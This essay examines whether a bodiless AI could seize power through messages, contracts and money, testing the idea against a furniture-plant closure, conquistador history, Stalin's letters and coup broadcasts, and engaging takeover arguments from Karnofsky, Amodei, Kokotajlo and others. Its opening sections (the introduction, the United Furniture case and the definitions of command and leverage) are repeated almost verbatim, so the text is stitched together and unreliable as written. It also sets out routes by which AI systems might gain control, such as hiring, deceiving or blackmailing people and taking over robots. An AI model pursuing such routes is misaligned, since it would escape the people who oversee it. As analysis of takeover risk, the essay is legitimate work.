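# Power through command and communication: can an AI without a body rule by orders, contracts and money?

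## What is the argument that power runs through words and not muscles?

People who run large organisations do little of the physical work themselves. A president signs an order, a general radios a unit, or a chief executive approves a budget, and other people carry out the work. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence argue that if the greatest human power consists mostly of sending messages that others act on, an AI system that can send messages might gain the same kind of power without a robot body. They usually make this argument in reply to the objection that a program on a server can't do anything to anyone. Critics answer that people act on messages only because of things outside the message, namely wages, loyalty, courts, and ultimately police and soldiers.

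### From a text message to an idle factory

Shortly before midnight on 21 November 2022, United Furniture Industries, a furniture maker in Tupelo, Mississippi, sent its workers an email and a text message telling them not to come in the next day. About 2,700 people lost their jobs, most of them in northeast Mississippi and others in North Carolina and California, according to AP's *Mississippi-based furniture company lays off 2,700 workers* (2022). The company cited an instruction from its board and "unforeseen business circumstances".

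The board's decision had no physical effect by itself. Someone typed it up and sent it to the workers' phones, when many of them were asleep. Some never saw the message and set off for their Tuesday shifts as usual, Fox Business' *United Furniture fires thousands by text days before Thanksgiving* reported, so the order did not change what they did. Those who had read it had no reason to set off, and a production line stops when nobody is there to run it. The company also told drivers who were out on deliveries to turn round. They were to take equipment, stock and paperwork to one of three depots, in North Carolina, Mississippi or California, according to FreightWaves' *Mass firing blindsides former UFI employees, truck drivers*. The article found 42 drivers and 40 trucks listed for the firm in a federal register.

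The company had just fired the drivers with immediate effect, so it had no future wages to offer them, and it had nobody else in the cab. But it still owned the trucks, and a driver who kept one risked legal trouble for keeping somebody else's property. The law also protected the drivers, at least on paper. FreightWaves' *Former employee sues United Furniture Industries over mass firing* describes a federal lawsuit alleging that the company broke the WARN Act, which requires employers to give workers 60 days' written notice of a closure like this one.

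A message closed the factory without any physical work by the directors. But a closure is a favorable example for the view that words are enough, because its physical result is mostly that people stop doing things. To open a furniture plant by text message, the directors would need a couple of thousand people to turn up every day and do the work properly.

Orders from the top sometimes reach workers through supervisors in person rather than by phone. Labor Notes' *‘Treated Worse than Cattle’* (2026) describes how the meat company Tyson shut its beef plant in Joslin, Illinois, on 14 August 2026 and laid off 2,500 people. The afternoon shift arrived to find the plant closed, and two mid-level supervisors came outside in tears. The supervisors broke the news in person, but their distress did not change the outcome.

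### Command, power and leverage

Each of these messages was a *command*, an instruction that the receiver treats as a reason to act because of who gives it. Nobody at United Furniture had to convince the drivers that the trucks should come back. *Persuasion* is getting someone to act by changing what they believe or want, without claiming authority. *Coercion* is getting someone to comply by force or the threat of it. Real orders tend to blend these, and the order to the drivers was a command backed only remotely by coercion. *Legitimacy* is the belief among those under command that the commander has a right to command. People can believe this of a commander who has no moral right to command.

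A *disembodied AI* is an AI system that acts only by sending and receiving data, with no robot body of its own. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), gives a fairly full picture of one. Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic, and the system he describes has every interface that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can take directions from people and give them, order materials and direct experiments. It has no physical form, though it can operate robots or laboratory equipment through a computer. (A robot that it steers in this way is somebody's equipment at the far end of a connection, so the system still counts as disembodied.)

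A *digital channel* is any route by which data alone has an effect, including messages, calls, documents, payments and software. Some channels end in a machine, as when a command to a self-driving car turns the wheels regardless of what anyone thinks of the sender. The argument about power through words is mostly about channels that end in a person, who can refuse.

"Power" also needs to be divided into two kinds. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes *power over* from *power to*. He takes the first from the political scientist Robert Dahl, for whom one person has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do things the second would not otherwise do. Power to is the ability to bring things about, which Bales describes as the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. A hermit with good tools, for example,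 has some power to do things but no power over anyone.

Having power over people doesn't always take anything away from them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and for their good. It would be odd to call the players disempowered. Bales calls power over people domination when it is morally illegitimate, and suggests that one plausible mark of illegitimacy is that the holder can act against the interests of the people underneath, or without regard to them. This matters for AI because a system could gain a lot of power to do things, for instance by earning money, while humans kept their own. Bales thinks writers on AI takeover have neglected the step from AI systems gaining power to humans losing it. He concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require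 AI systems to become extremely powerful, and he considers the case for expecting that speculative.

*Strategic leverage* is the ability to change large outcomes against the wishes of capable opponents. An AI that runs a warehouse for a satisfied owner acts with permission, so it has no strategic leverage, even if it directs many people. United Furniture's board had power over 2,700 people but not much leverage, since it still had to answer to a federal court in Mississippi. Amodei has leverage in mind when he imagines a population of AI systems "imposing its will on everyone else". I think much of the disagreement about disembodied AI comes from confusing power over people with strategic leverage, which leads people to treat examples of delegated work as evidence about conquest.

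## What is the argument that power runs through words and not muscles?

People who run large organisations do very little of the physical work themselves. A president signs an order, a general radios a unit, a chief executive approves a budget, and other people carry out the work. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence argue that if the greatest human power consists mostly of sending messages that others act on, an AI system that can send messages might gain the same kind of power without a robot body. They usually make this argument in reply to the objection that a program on a server can't do anything to anybody. Critics answer that people act on messages only because of things outside the message: wages, loyalty, courts, and ultimately police and soldiers.

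### From a text message to an idle factory

Shortly before midnight on 21 November 2022, United Furniture Industries, a furniture maker in Tupelo, Mississippi, told its workers by email and text message not to come in the next day. About 2,700 people lost their jobs, most of them in northeast Mississippi and others in North Carolina and California, according to AP's *Mississippi-based furniture company lays off 2,700 workers* (2022). The company cited an instruction from its board of directors and "unforeseen business circumstances".

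Several steps lay between the board's decision and the idle factory. The decision by itself moved nothing. Someone typed it up and sent it, and it reached the workers as data on their phones, when many of them were asleep. Some never saw the message, so it had no effect on them and they set off for their Tuesday shifts as usual, as Fox Business' *United Furniture fires thousands by text days before Thanksgiving* reported. Those who had read it had no reason to set off, and without workers the production line stopped. Meanwhile the company told drivers who were out on deliveries to turn round and take equipment, stock and paperwork to one of three depots, in North Carolina, Mississippi or California, according to FreightWaves' *Mass firing blindsides former UFI employees, truck drivers*, which found 42 drivers and 40 trucks listed for the firm in a federal register.

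The company had just fired the drivers with immediate effect, so it had no future wages to offer them, and it had nobody else in the cabs. But it still owned the trucks, and a driver who kept one would have been keeping someone else's property and risking legal consequences. The company had legal obligations too, at least on paper. FreightWaves' *Former employee sues United Furniture Industries over mass firing* covered a federal lawsuit alleging that the company had broken the WARN Act by closing without 60 days' written notice.

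A message closed the factory without any director doing physical work. But a closure is a favorable example for the argument that words are enough, because its physical result is mostly that people stop doing things. Opening a furniture plant by text message would require a couple of thousand people to turn up every day and do the work properly.

Some orders from the top are delivered in person rather than by phone. Labor Notes' *‘Treated Worse than Cattle’* (2026) describes how the meat company Tyson shut its beef plant in Joslin, Illinois, on 14 August 2026 and laid off 2,500 people. The afternoon shift arrived to find the plant closed. Two mid-level supervisors came outside in tears and broke the news, but their distress did not change the outcome.

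### Command, power and leverage

Each of these messages was a *command*, an instruction that the receiver treats as a reason to act because of who gives it. Nobody at United Furniture had to convince the drivers that returning the trucks was a good idea. *Persuasion* is getting someone to act by changing what they believe or want, without claiming authority. *Coercion* is getting compliance by force or the threat of it. Real orders tend to mix these, and the order to the drivers was a command with a remote threat of force behind it. *Legitimacy* is the belief among those under command that the commander has a right to command. People can believe this of a commander who has no moral right.

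A *disembodied AI* is an AI system that acts only by sending and receiving data, with no robot body of its own. Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), gives a fairly full picture of one. Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic, and the system he describes has every interface that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can take directions from people and give them, order materials and direct experiments. It has no physical form, though it can operate robots or laboratory equipment through a computer. (A robot that it steers in this way is somebody's equipment at the far end of a connection, so the system still counts as disembodied.)

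A *digital channel* is any route by which data alone has an effect, including messages, calls, documents, payments and software. Some channels end in a machine. For example, a signal to a self-driving car turns the wheels regardless of what anyone thinks of the sender. The argument about power through words is mostly about channels that end in a person, who can refuse.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes *power over* from *power to*. He takes the first notion from the political scientist Robert Dahl: one person has power over another to the extent that they can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. Power to is the ability to bring things about, or in Bales's version, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. For example, a hermit with good tools has some *power to* but no *power over* anyone.

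Having power over people doesn't always take anything away from them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and for their good. It would be odd to call those players disempowered. Bales calls power over people domination when it is morally illegitimate, and suggests that one plausible mark of illegitimacy is that the holder could act against the interests of the people underneath. This matters for AI because a system could gain a lot of power to do things, for instance by earning money, while humans kept their own power. Bales thinks the literature on AI takeover has neglected the step from AI systems gaining power to humans losing it. He concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI empowerment, and he thinks the case for expecting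 empowerment that strong is speculative.

*Strategic leverage* is the ability to change large outcomes against the wishes of capable opponents. An AI that runs a warehouse for a satisfied owner acts with permission, so it has no strategic leverage however many people it directs. United Furniture's board had power over 2,700 people but not much leverage, since it had to answer to a federal court in Mississippi. Amodei is describing leverage when he imagines a population of AI systems "imposing its will on everyone else". It is easy to confuse the power to direct people with strategic leverage, and so to mistake an example of delegated work for evidence about conquest.

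### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. People exercise large-scale power mostly by giving orders, making contracts and paying.
2. Orders, contracts and payments can all travel through digital channels.
3. People would respond to them in much the same way if an AI sent them.
4. The sender needs nothing else. It can do without a body, legal standing or force of its own.

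If all four hold, an AI without a body could have the kind of power that presidents and chief executives have. Whether any AI would seek that power is a separate question.

The furniture case supports the first two premises about as well as a single case can. It gives no evidence on the third, because the workers had no reason to doubt that human directors had sent the message. The third premise also covers two different situations. In one, a board puts an AI in charge of closures and the staff know it, so the AI passes on human authority, much as Tyson's supervisors did. In the other, an AI that nobody appointed sends the same text on its own initiative.

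The case seems to count against the argument's fourth premise. The midnight text worked as an order because its sender controlled the payroll and owned the trucks, and none of that was in the message. The same text from a stranger would have been spam. A defender can reply that the directors held the payroll and the trucks through records such as share registers, bank balances and vehicle titles, not by muscle. That's a fair reply, but it leaves open why everyone else honours the records and what happens to people who don't.

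### How its proponents put it

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave an early popular version of the argument in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). He argues that a single superintelligence (a mind much more intelligent than any human) would be dangerous because it would have all of human civilisation around it to manipulate. He is answering the objection that it would be as helpless as a single human dropped among lions with no materials to build anything. Persuasion is a skill like any other, he argues, and a mind far beyond ours might read the hopes and fears of everyone it negotiates with. His example is Hitler, who in his telling used oratory and a feel for people's darkest prejudices to take over a continent. Alexander treats Hitler as a lower bound, since a superhuman persuader should do no worse than a human one. He uses Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of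 Bitcoin, as a similar lower bound for programming.

The bound holds only if Hitler's power came from his oratory. If he also needed a party and an office, a far better speaker who lacked both might get less far than he did. Alexander's own example of the lions supports this, since the superintelligence's surroundings save it from the fate of the lone human. Skill at winning followers, which takes persuasion, also doesn't guarantee skill at governing through them, which is largely a matter of command.

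In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, does not assume superhuman skill. He supposes that AI systems are extremely numerous and about as able as people, each capable of anything a human could do working remotely from a computer. By "defeat" he means an outcome in which all of us could be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. To show how AIs without bodies could do this, he compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who set out to bring down our civilisation "just by using the Internet". He argues that a large population of disembodied AIs should worry us for the same reason those humans would.

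The comparison is good because it removes the machine and leaves only the lack of bodies. Anyone who would fear the humans on the other planet can't then say that AI is harmless *because* it has no body. But the comparison doesn't support the third premise, because its senders are human. Someone on Earth might follow a human voice from another planet out of a shared faith or cause, but might not follow a program. Karnofsky's own scenario also doesn't rely on words alone to the end. His AIs recruit allies through deception, threats or honest promises, make money, and use both the allies and the money to get robots and weapons. In that version, words are a way to get force, so the fourth premise has to hold only for a while.

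The argument was still in use in 2026, when Amodei asked what a national security adviser should make of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with perhaps 50 million members, each more capable than any Nobel laureate. He thinks it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He calls its lack of a body the "best possible counterargument" and answers it briefly. The geniuses could take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars, or speed up the building of new ones, and a footnote adds that they could manipulate people or "simply pay" them. He then doubts that they would need a physical presence at all, because people already do so much on behalf of others they have never met.

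People do work for employers they have never met, as Amodei observes. A driver in Mississippi might never have met a director of the company, but could be confident that the directors existed, that the company had a bank account, and that a court had authority over both. Amodei's observation does not cover an employer with no legal existence. Still, AI agents can already pay people to act for them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an AI agent that hires a person indirectly gains that person's physical abilities, and cites RentAHuman, a service built for AI agents to hire people.

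### Stephen Hawking's cat

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski attacked this line of thought in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016, which he published as *Superintelligence* (2016). He imagined the physicist Stephen Hawking, almost completely paralysed by motor neurone disease, wanting to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could model the cat's behaviour and work out ways to persuade it, but if the cat didn't want to go in, he could do nothing, despite his greater intelligence. Cegłowski expected listeners to call the example a cheat, and replied that an AI would also start out without a body, on a server somewhere, and "would have to talk to people to get what it wants".

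He gave a second example to show that his point didn't depend only on the wheelchair. Einstein, whom he describes as burly, could try to grab the cat, but then Einstein would be relying on brute force, and the cat might do pretty well. He is making two claims. One is that a mind without hands can't make anything happen. The other is that if the gap in intelligence is big enough, the smarter party may be unable to think like the other, and therefore unable to manage it, even with hands. Ten years later, Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) retold the cat argument approvingly.

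The obvious reply is that Hawking could ask somebody to put the cat in the carrier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, made this point in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). An AI that needed a cat caught could hire someone on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, "like anyone else". More generally, MIRI argued that an internet connection is enough in a modern economy, because an AI could use it to trade shares, email subordinates, hire freelancers or permanent staff, phone people and rent computers.

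This answers the first claim but doesn't fully answer the second. In Cegłowski's analogy the cat stands for people, so if we are all cats to the AI, there is no helpful human to do the lifting. MIRI also gave a stronger reply, which is that humans aren't cats. We cooperate, and we act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so a speech or text channel is enough to persuade, hire or blackmail us. A cat can't read an offer of forty dollars. The gap in intelligence between an AI and a person might be wider than the one between Hawking and a cat, but the AI can still make use of the person's language and bank account.

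Having a body is therefore unnecessary when other people are willing to act for you. Hawking is decent evidence for this, since he got a great deal done through other people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats "AI has no body" as a standard objection and does not include a body among its conditions for a catastrophe caused by an autonomous AI. Those conditions do include access to the outside world, however, and a whole chapter explains why intelligence alone is not enough, contrasting it with resources and with coordination.

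The exchange leaves open why people would be willing to help. Hawking had a Cambridge chair, an income, and the legal capacity to employ whomever he liked, and some of the people around him were presumably fond of him. The person from TaskRabbit comes because the website will pass on the money, and because catching a cat is harmless and nobody objects to it. Strategic leverage requires jobs that other people would fight to prevent, and fewer people will be willing to do those, since each has more to lose. People would also go along with the items on MIRI's list for quite different reasons. A freelancer works for the fee, a blackmail victim gives in to a threat, and a subordinate answers the email because somebody made the sender the boss. An AI with the same internet connection would still have to get that appointment from someone, or pass for a person who has it.

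## Did history's conquerors and dictators rule by words?

Conquerors and dictators are a hard test of the first premise, about orders, contracts and payments, because we would most expect them to have used force instead. Hernán Cortés, the argument goes, began with very little, as would an AI that nobody had appointed to any position. He landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell a little over two years later.

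### Cortés and his allies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who says plainly that he is no historian, uses the conquest to argue against a common assumption that a small AI could take over only with something like godlike technology, since it would have to be stronger than everyone else put together. He replies that the Spaniards had no such technology and started with a tiny fraction of their enemies' strength. By the final assault on the island capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and had gained between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors as allies.

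In a talk a few months later, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The would-be ruler offers a better *focal point* than rival claimants do, meaning an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to. Each victory brings in allies for the next fight, so a small force can grow.

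Kokotajlo attributes conquest to more than the talking in the quoted phrase. His next sentence adds defeating your rivals in battle, and he credits technology as well as diplomacy. He uses a thought experiment to argue that weapons weren't the only reason the Spaniards won. Suppose Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, even though they knew the country far better. He concludes that the Spaniards also had more diplomatic and strategic cunning, which they had probably learned from earlier conquests. That may be right, but the warriors would also have lacked Spain's backing. They could not have presented themselves as envoys of a great king across the sea, or expected ships from him. Kokotajlo allows that the claim to represent a large state may have been crucial in getting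 Cortés an audience.

Historians accept that the Spaniards were a small minority of the force that besieged Tenochtitlán. Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021) puts them at under 1%. But the claim that the rest were obeying Cortés is doubtful.

Tlaxcala, a state to the east that had held out against the Aztecs for decades, supplied Cortés's most important allies. Its forces fought the Spaniards in September 1519 before joining them, the archaeologist David Carballo writes in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021). Tlaxcala provided tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food and a safe place to retreat to. Carballo thinks the two sides understood the alliance differently. In central Mexico a victorious city usually took tribute and left the losers to run their own affairs, so the Tlaxcalans had little reason to expect that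 defeating the Aztecs would put them under a more intrusive empire.

The historian Matthew Restall goes further in *When Montezuma Met Cortés*. Cañizares-Esguerra summarized his account with approval in a 2019 review. In that account, the Tlaxcalans chose the Spaniards' route to the capital and planned the massacre at Cholula along the way, to punish a city that had recently deserted them for the Aztecs. The final siege, in the same account, was a war among factions of the local nobility. Cañizares-Esguerra calls Cortés and his captains "puppets".

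If Restall is even partly right, Cortés joined a war that others were already fighting and brought something they could use. An outsider can achieve a lot this way, and an AI might do the same through ambitious people. But Cortés had little persuading to do, because the Tlaxcalans already wanted the Aztecs gone, and command came much later. When Tenochtitlan fell, two native states, not the Spanish, were poised to dominate the region, according to Oxford University Press's account of the siege, and the wars of invasion went on for another 26 years.

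Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, attributes the allies' loyalty instead to steel, horses and ships. She quotes Cortés's own report that he burnt more than ten Tlaxcalan villages before Tlaxcala sued for peace. Later the Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, offered a year's relief from taxes to those who refrained from joining the Spaniards. Townsend calls this a "distant carrot" compared with the immediate threat of mounted lancers riding through town. This is perhaps the clearest case in the conquest of an offer sent by messenger failing against force on the spot.

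Moctezuma's own power had depended heavily on messages. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire* describes how the Aztecs mostly left conquered cities under their own rulers and demanded tribute. They relied on a reputation for overwhelming force to enforce these demands. This rule at a distance worked well until subject cities saw somebody else win battles.

In the summer of 1521, after the defenders captured dozens of Spaniards and killed them on the main temple, many of the allies went home. Cortés wrote that the allies returned once a ship had brought powder and crossbows. Townsend finds this convincing, though she also warns that his letters are heavily political. He wanted more support from Spain, so he had a motive to write that ships made the difference. Townsend agrees that without native allies the Spaniards would have starved or lost, but she thinks Europeans were bound to win eventually,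 which is hard to reconcile with Restall's view. According to the review article *Exorcising the ghosts of Prescott from conquest historiography*, some newer histories abandon explanations based on technology and disease altogether.

Critics told Kokotajlo that smallpox, which swept through Mexico in the middle of the war, explained the result better than cunning did. This objection gave him the most trouble. He added a caveat that small forces can win in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. His best evidence is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who took strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand men, and had no plague or civil war to help him. Afonso relied on local allies too. But he wanted ports rather than whole empires, and he had better ships than his enemies, which is a large advantage when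 attacking a port.

### Two captive emperors

On 16 November 1532, in the plaza of the Inca city of Cajamarca, 168 Spaniards under Francisco Pizarro ambushed the emperor Atahualpa, massacred his guards and seized him, as Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* relates. Pizarro had got near the emperor by promising that he came in peace. For months afterwards he gave the Incas orders through his prisoner, in Kokotajlo's summary, and he collected a large ransom before executing him. Atahualpa's subjects obeyed these orders, but Pizarro could give them because his men had physically captured the emperor. An AI without a body would need people or machines to do that.

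In the traditional story, Cortés took Moctezuma prisoner within a week or so of reaching Tenochtitlan and ruled through him for months. Townsend finds this hard to believe, because about 500 Spaniards with a single translator depended for every meal on a city of a quarter of a million people. She dates the arrest to April 1520, when a rival Spanish army had landed and Cortés had nothing left to lose. According to Cañizares-Esguerra, Restall denies that Moctezuma was ever a prisoner.

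According to Townsend, Moctezuma, in chains, spoke from the rooftops and asked his warriors to lay down their arms, but they fought on and drove the Spaniards out. The American Historical Association's *Some interpretive ideas* reports that Cortés lost two thirds of his men when they first fled the city. Atahualpa's subjects had kept obeying him in captivity, and they seem to have believed that he would be safe as long as they cooperated. Moctezuma's subjects had just seen the Spaniards massacre people at a religious festival, and they could easily discount an order to stop fighting from a man under Spanish guard.

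### Rule by letter

Cortés's superior, Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, had sponsored the expedition and tried to control him from a distance. Once ashore, Cortés ignored Velázquez's orders, founded a town and chose a council that would give him authority instead, as HistoryNet describes. Velázquez then sent an army about twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. He later defended himself with a Castilian legal principle, *obedezco pero no cumplo* ("I obey but do not carry out"). Mexico News Daily's *Historian's book strives to better understand Mexico's Spanish invaders* explains that obeying an order could mean listening to it without acting on it, if local conditions called for something else.

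The English East India Company had the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Its directors met in London and governed by letter. A letter took about six months to reach Calcutta by sail, so a director might wait a year or more for a reply. The directors mostly wanted trade and dividends, and wars were expensive. But in 1757 their agent Robert Clive plotted with local nobles and bankers to replace the ruler of Bengal, and defeated him at Plassey. The directors found out months later. In 1784 Parliament declared schemes of conquest in India repugnant to the nation's wish, honour and policy. Richard Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, still conquered much of India. He left amid criticism in 1805, but the Company kept most of the territory.

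The directors had plenty of *power to*, and could send out fleets, silver and recruits by writing letters. Their *power over* their own agents was more uneven. They could choose a man before he sailed, make him sign a covenant and dismiss him years later, but in between he read their orders and decided how far to follow them. An AI's messages would arrive in a fraction of a second, which would remove the worst of the delay. But the directors also knew India mainly through self-serving reports from the people they were trying to control, and faster messages would not have made those reports more reliable.

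For two or three months of each year from 1931 to 1936, Stalin governed by handwritten letter and coded telegram from his house on the Black Sea. *The Stalin-Kaganovich correspondence, 1931-36* (Davies, 2003) contains translations of 180 messages between him and his most trusted deputy, Lazar Kaganovich, who was in charge in Moscow while he was away. In July 1932 Stalin proposed from the south that theft of collective-farm property should be punished by death, or by ten years in a camp if there were mitigating circumstances. The decree came out on 7 August. He also dealt with small matters. Russia's Presidential Library lists an October 1933 telegram in which Kaganovich and Vyacheslav Molotov sent him a draft press statement about Soviet journalists whom Germany had barred from a trial in Leipzig, along with his handwritten reply.

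*Des lettres comme action* (Cohen, 1997) rightly treats such letters as a means of action in their own right. For weeks at a time, one of the most powerful men alive exercised his power by reading and writing. No other dictator's record supports the first premise better.

Historians disagree about how Stalin acquired such obedient correspondents. The usual explanation is that he controlled appointments. Michigan State University's *Lenin's Succession* describes him bringing trusted supporters into the central party apparatus and tightening his control of provincial posts. If so, his power came through paperwork from the beginning. But Harris (2017), in *The Bolshevik Party Transformed*, finds very little evidence in the archives that Stalin appointed people for their loyalty to him. The party had grown from about 20,000 members in early 1917 to more than 500,000 by the mid-1920s, and its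 records describe his office as assigning officials "completely blindly".

Harris thinks the provincial party secretaries had their own reasons to back Stalin. His rival Leon Trotsky was demanding that members elect all party committees. A secretary with a half-literate membership and a district full of feuds would have expected elections to end in disaster, and they would also have put the secretary's own job to a vote. If Harris is right, the secretaries helped Stalin rise for the same reason the Tlaxcalans helped Cortés, which was to protect interests they already had.

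Neither account describes Stalin as an orator. In the early 1920s he was almost unknown to the Soviet public, and *Revolution and Politics in Russia* says that he "accumulated great power before he acquired fame". Stalin rose through committee work in the same period as Hitler, which weakens Scott Alexander's use of Hitler's speeches to show how far persuasion can take someone. The men who received Stalin's letters from the Black Sea had worked with him for years and knew what his police could do to them.

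### Two broadcasts that worked

French generals backed by paratroopers seized Algiers on the night of 21 April 1961 to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. De Gaulle was in Paris, across the Mediterranean from the soldiers who mattered most. On the evening of 23 April he spoke on television and radio, wearing his old general's uniform, and forbade every French citizen, above all soldiers, to carry out the plotters' orders. Conscripts in Algeria heard him on transistor radios, and many refused to cooperate with rebel officers. The putsch collapsed within three days.

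The speech had help from within the military. Several senior commanders had hung back from the start, and air crews flew transport planes to France, where the plotters couldn't use them. The speech was also easy to obey because its orders, like those in the midnight text to the furniture workers, were mostly about what not to do. A conscript could comply by staying in barracks.

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army attempted a coup. It sent tanks into the streets, blocked the Bosphorus bridges and made a newsreader on state television read out its statement. The president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, was on holiday on the coast. Shortly after midnight he spoke by video call on the private channel CNN Türk, where the presenter held a phone up to the studio camera, and he told people to go out to the squares and airports. Large crowds went, and mosques repeated the call through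 their loudspeakers. About 250 people died resisting the coup, which had largely failed by morning. Erdoğan asked more of his listeners than de Gaulle had, because going out meant facing tanks. Their response is therefore much better evidence than de Gaulle's speech of what a leader can do by speaking from a distance.

Even so, most of the army never joined the coup, and the police fought it. The plotters also left private television and the mobile networks running. They sent soldiers to Erdoğan's hotel, but he had already left. If the soldiers had arrived earlier, he might have become a captive like Atahualpa, and his phone would not have helped him.

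Comparing de Gaulle in 1940 with de Gaulle in 1961 is useful because it offers a rare case of the same speaker in a very different office. On 18 June 1940 he broadcast from the BBC in London, calling on French soldiers to join him and fight on. He was a recently promoted brigadier general who had just lost his junior government post when the French government fell. Few people heard him. By the end of July roughly 7,000 had joined, and he built up his forces from there with British money and bases. In 1961 he was the head of state, and about three quarters of voters had backed his Algerian policy in a referendum that January. A great deal else had changed too, starting with the fact that France was losing a war in June 1940.

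### Orders that nobody carried out

Adolf Hitler still held all his offices in the spring of 1945. On 19 March he decreed the destruction of transport, communications, industry and supplies that the advancing enemy could use. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, worked to limit the decree's effect, and many officers, local officials and factory managers ignored it or did the minimum. The managers had reason to spare their own factories even without Speer's urging. Speer later presented himself as the hero of this episode, but historians discount a good part of his account.

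On 21 April, with Soviet troops reaching the edge of Berlin, Hitler ordered the SS general Felix Steiner to attack from the north and relieve the city. Steiner had very few troops fit for an attack and didn't launch one. Hitler then counted on the Twelfth Army under Walther Wenck. It turned towards Berlin and got close to Potsdam, but Wenck then used it to help soldiers and civilians escape to the west.

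The demolition decree reached people who could have carried it out, but most chose not to. The order to Steiner failed because most of Steiner's army did not exist. Hitler was directing the war from a bunker by telephone and radio, and he could give the order without learning that there was nobody to execute it. Yet his authority did not collapse everywhere at once. Summary courts were still having deserters hanged in the same weeks, and his authority lasted longest where armed men were still willing to enforce it on weaker people.

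Being physically present did not keep Nicolae Ceaușescu in power. On 21 December 1989, a few days after his forces had shot protesters in the city of Timișoara, the Romanian dictator spoke from a balcony in Bucharest to a crowd of perhaps 100,000 that the party had assembled. Some of the crowd began to shout and jeer. He stopped, raised a hand and repeatedly called "Allo!", then promised a rise in the minimum wage. State television was showing the speech live, and viewers saw his face before it cut the picture. Security forces still fired on protesters that night. The next day the army changed sides, and he fled from the roof by helicopter. A firing squad shot him and his wife on Christmas Day.

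So a president on a phone screen got people into the streets, while a dictator standing in front of his own crowd could not quiet it, even though he had a state broadcaster and a secret police and was offering money. Physical presence explains very little of the difference.

### Where the listeners came from

All of these speakers, including the ones who failed, began with people who were used to listening to them or had some reason to. De Gaulle and Erdoğan were heads of state. The Company's directors had a royal charter and a payroll, and Stalin had the party. Even Cortés had several hundred armed followers before he met any Aztecs, and he acted in the name of a king. EBSCO's *Pizarro Conquers the Incas in Peru* notes that Pizarro went back to Spain for Charles V's authorisation before his conquest.

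They had built most of these followings face to face. Erdoğan spent decades in party branches and was mayor of Istanbul before he led the country. The Company's agents in India raised its armies there, which is partly why those agents could disobey London.

Ruhollah Khomeini is probably the hardest case for this pattern. The Shah's government expelled him from Iran in 1964, and for more than 14 years he reached his followers there through letters, visitors and, increasingly, cassette tapes. In the last months he also dictated messages by telephone from a village outside Paris. He flew home to enormous crowds on 1 February 1979, and the old government fell ten days later. He may have the best claim of anyone to have brought down a state with audio recordings, but he relied on a network of clergy to distribute them. He had taught the core of that network in person in Qom, including many of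 the men who copied the tapes and played them in mosques.

The first premise is therefore fairly well supported for people who already run an organisation. They run it mostly by words, and distance hinders them less than one might think. The historical evidence is much weaker that someone can gain an organisation by words, at least without fighting or years of personal contact. But before the telephone there was hardly any way to build a close following except in person, so we can't tell from the record whether meeting people was necessary or just the only method available.

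### The expeditions that starved

These people are all famous, which makes them a biased sample. Kokotajlo anticipates the objection that he cherry-picked his cases. He replies that three spectacular conquerors from the same part of Europe in the same few decades can't be a coincidence, and that there were few failures to count against them, since the Americas had only two empires of that size. He also says he had never heard of Afonso until he predicted a third example and went looking for one. That successful prediction is some evidence for his view, but a search for successful conquerors will tend to miss the ones who failed.

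Asked at his talk about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar, and said this very nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the army that Velázquez sent after Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men. Four of those who marched inland are known to have survived. A Jesuit mission arrived in Virginia in 1570. According to The New York Review of Books, its interpreter led a rebellion that killed all but one of the Europeans. Philip II then gave up exploring that coast.

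It's plausible that these parties failed because they found no empire to capture, but that changes the lesson. A few hundred men could take over a large existing hierarchy, with its tribute lists and resentful subjects, but they often died where there was none.

The surviving accounts are also skewed, because veterans of the Mexican war wrote to promote themselves and royal chroniclers embellished. According to HistoryNet's summary of Restall's book, Cortés was "a mediocre captain" who had incredible luck and survived a civil war among other people. If that is right, much of the cunning that Kokotajlo sees in the conquistadors may be luck that they later presented as skill.

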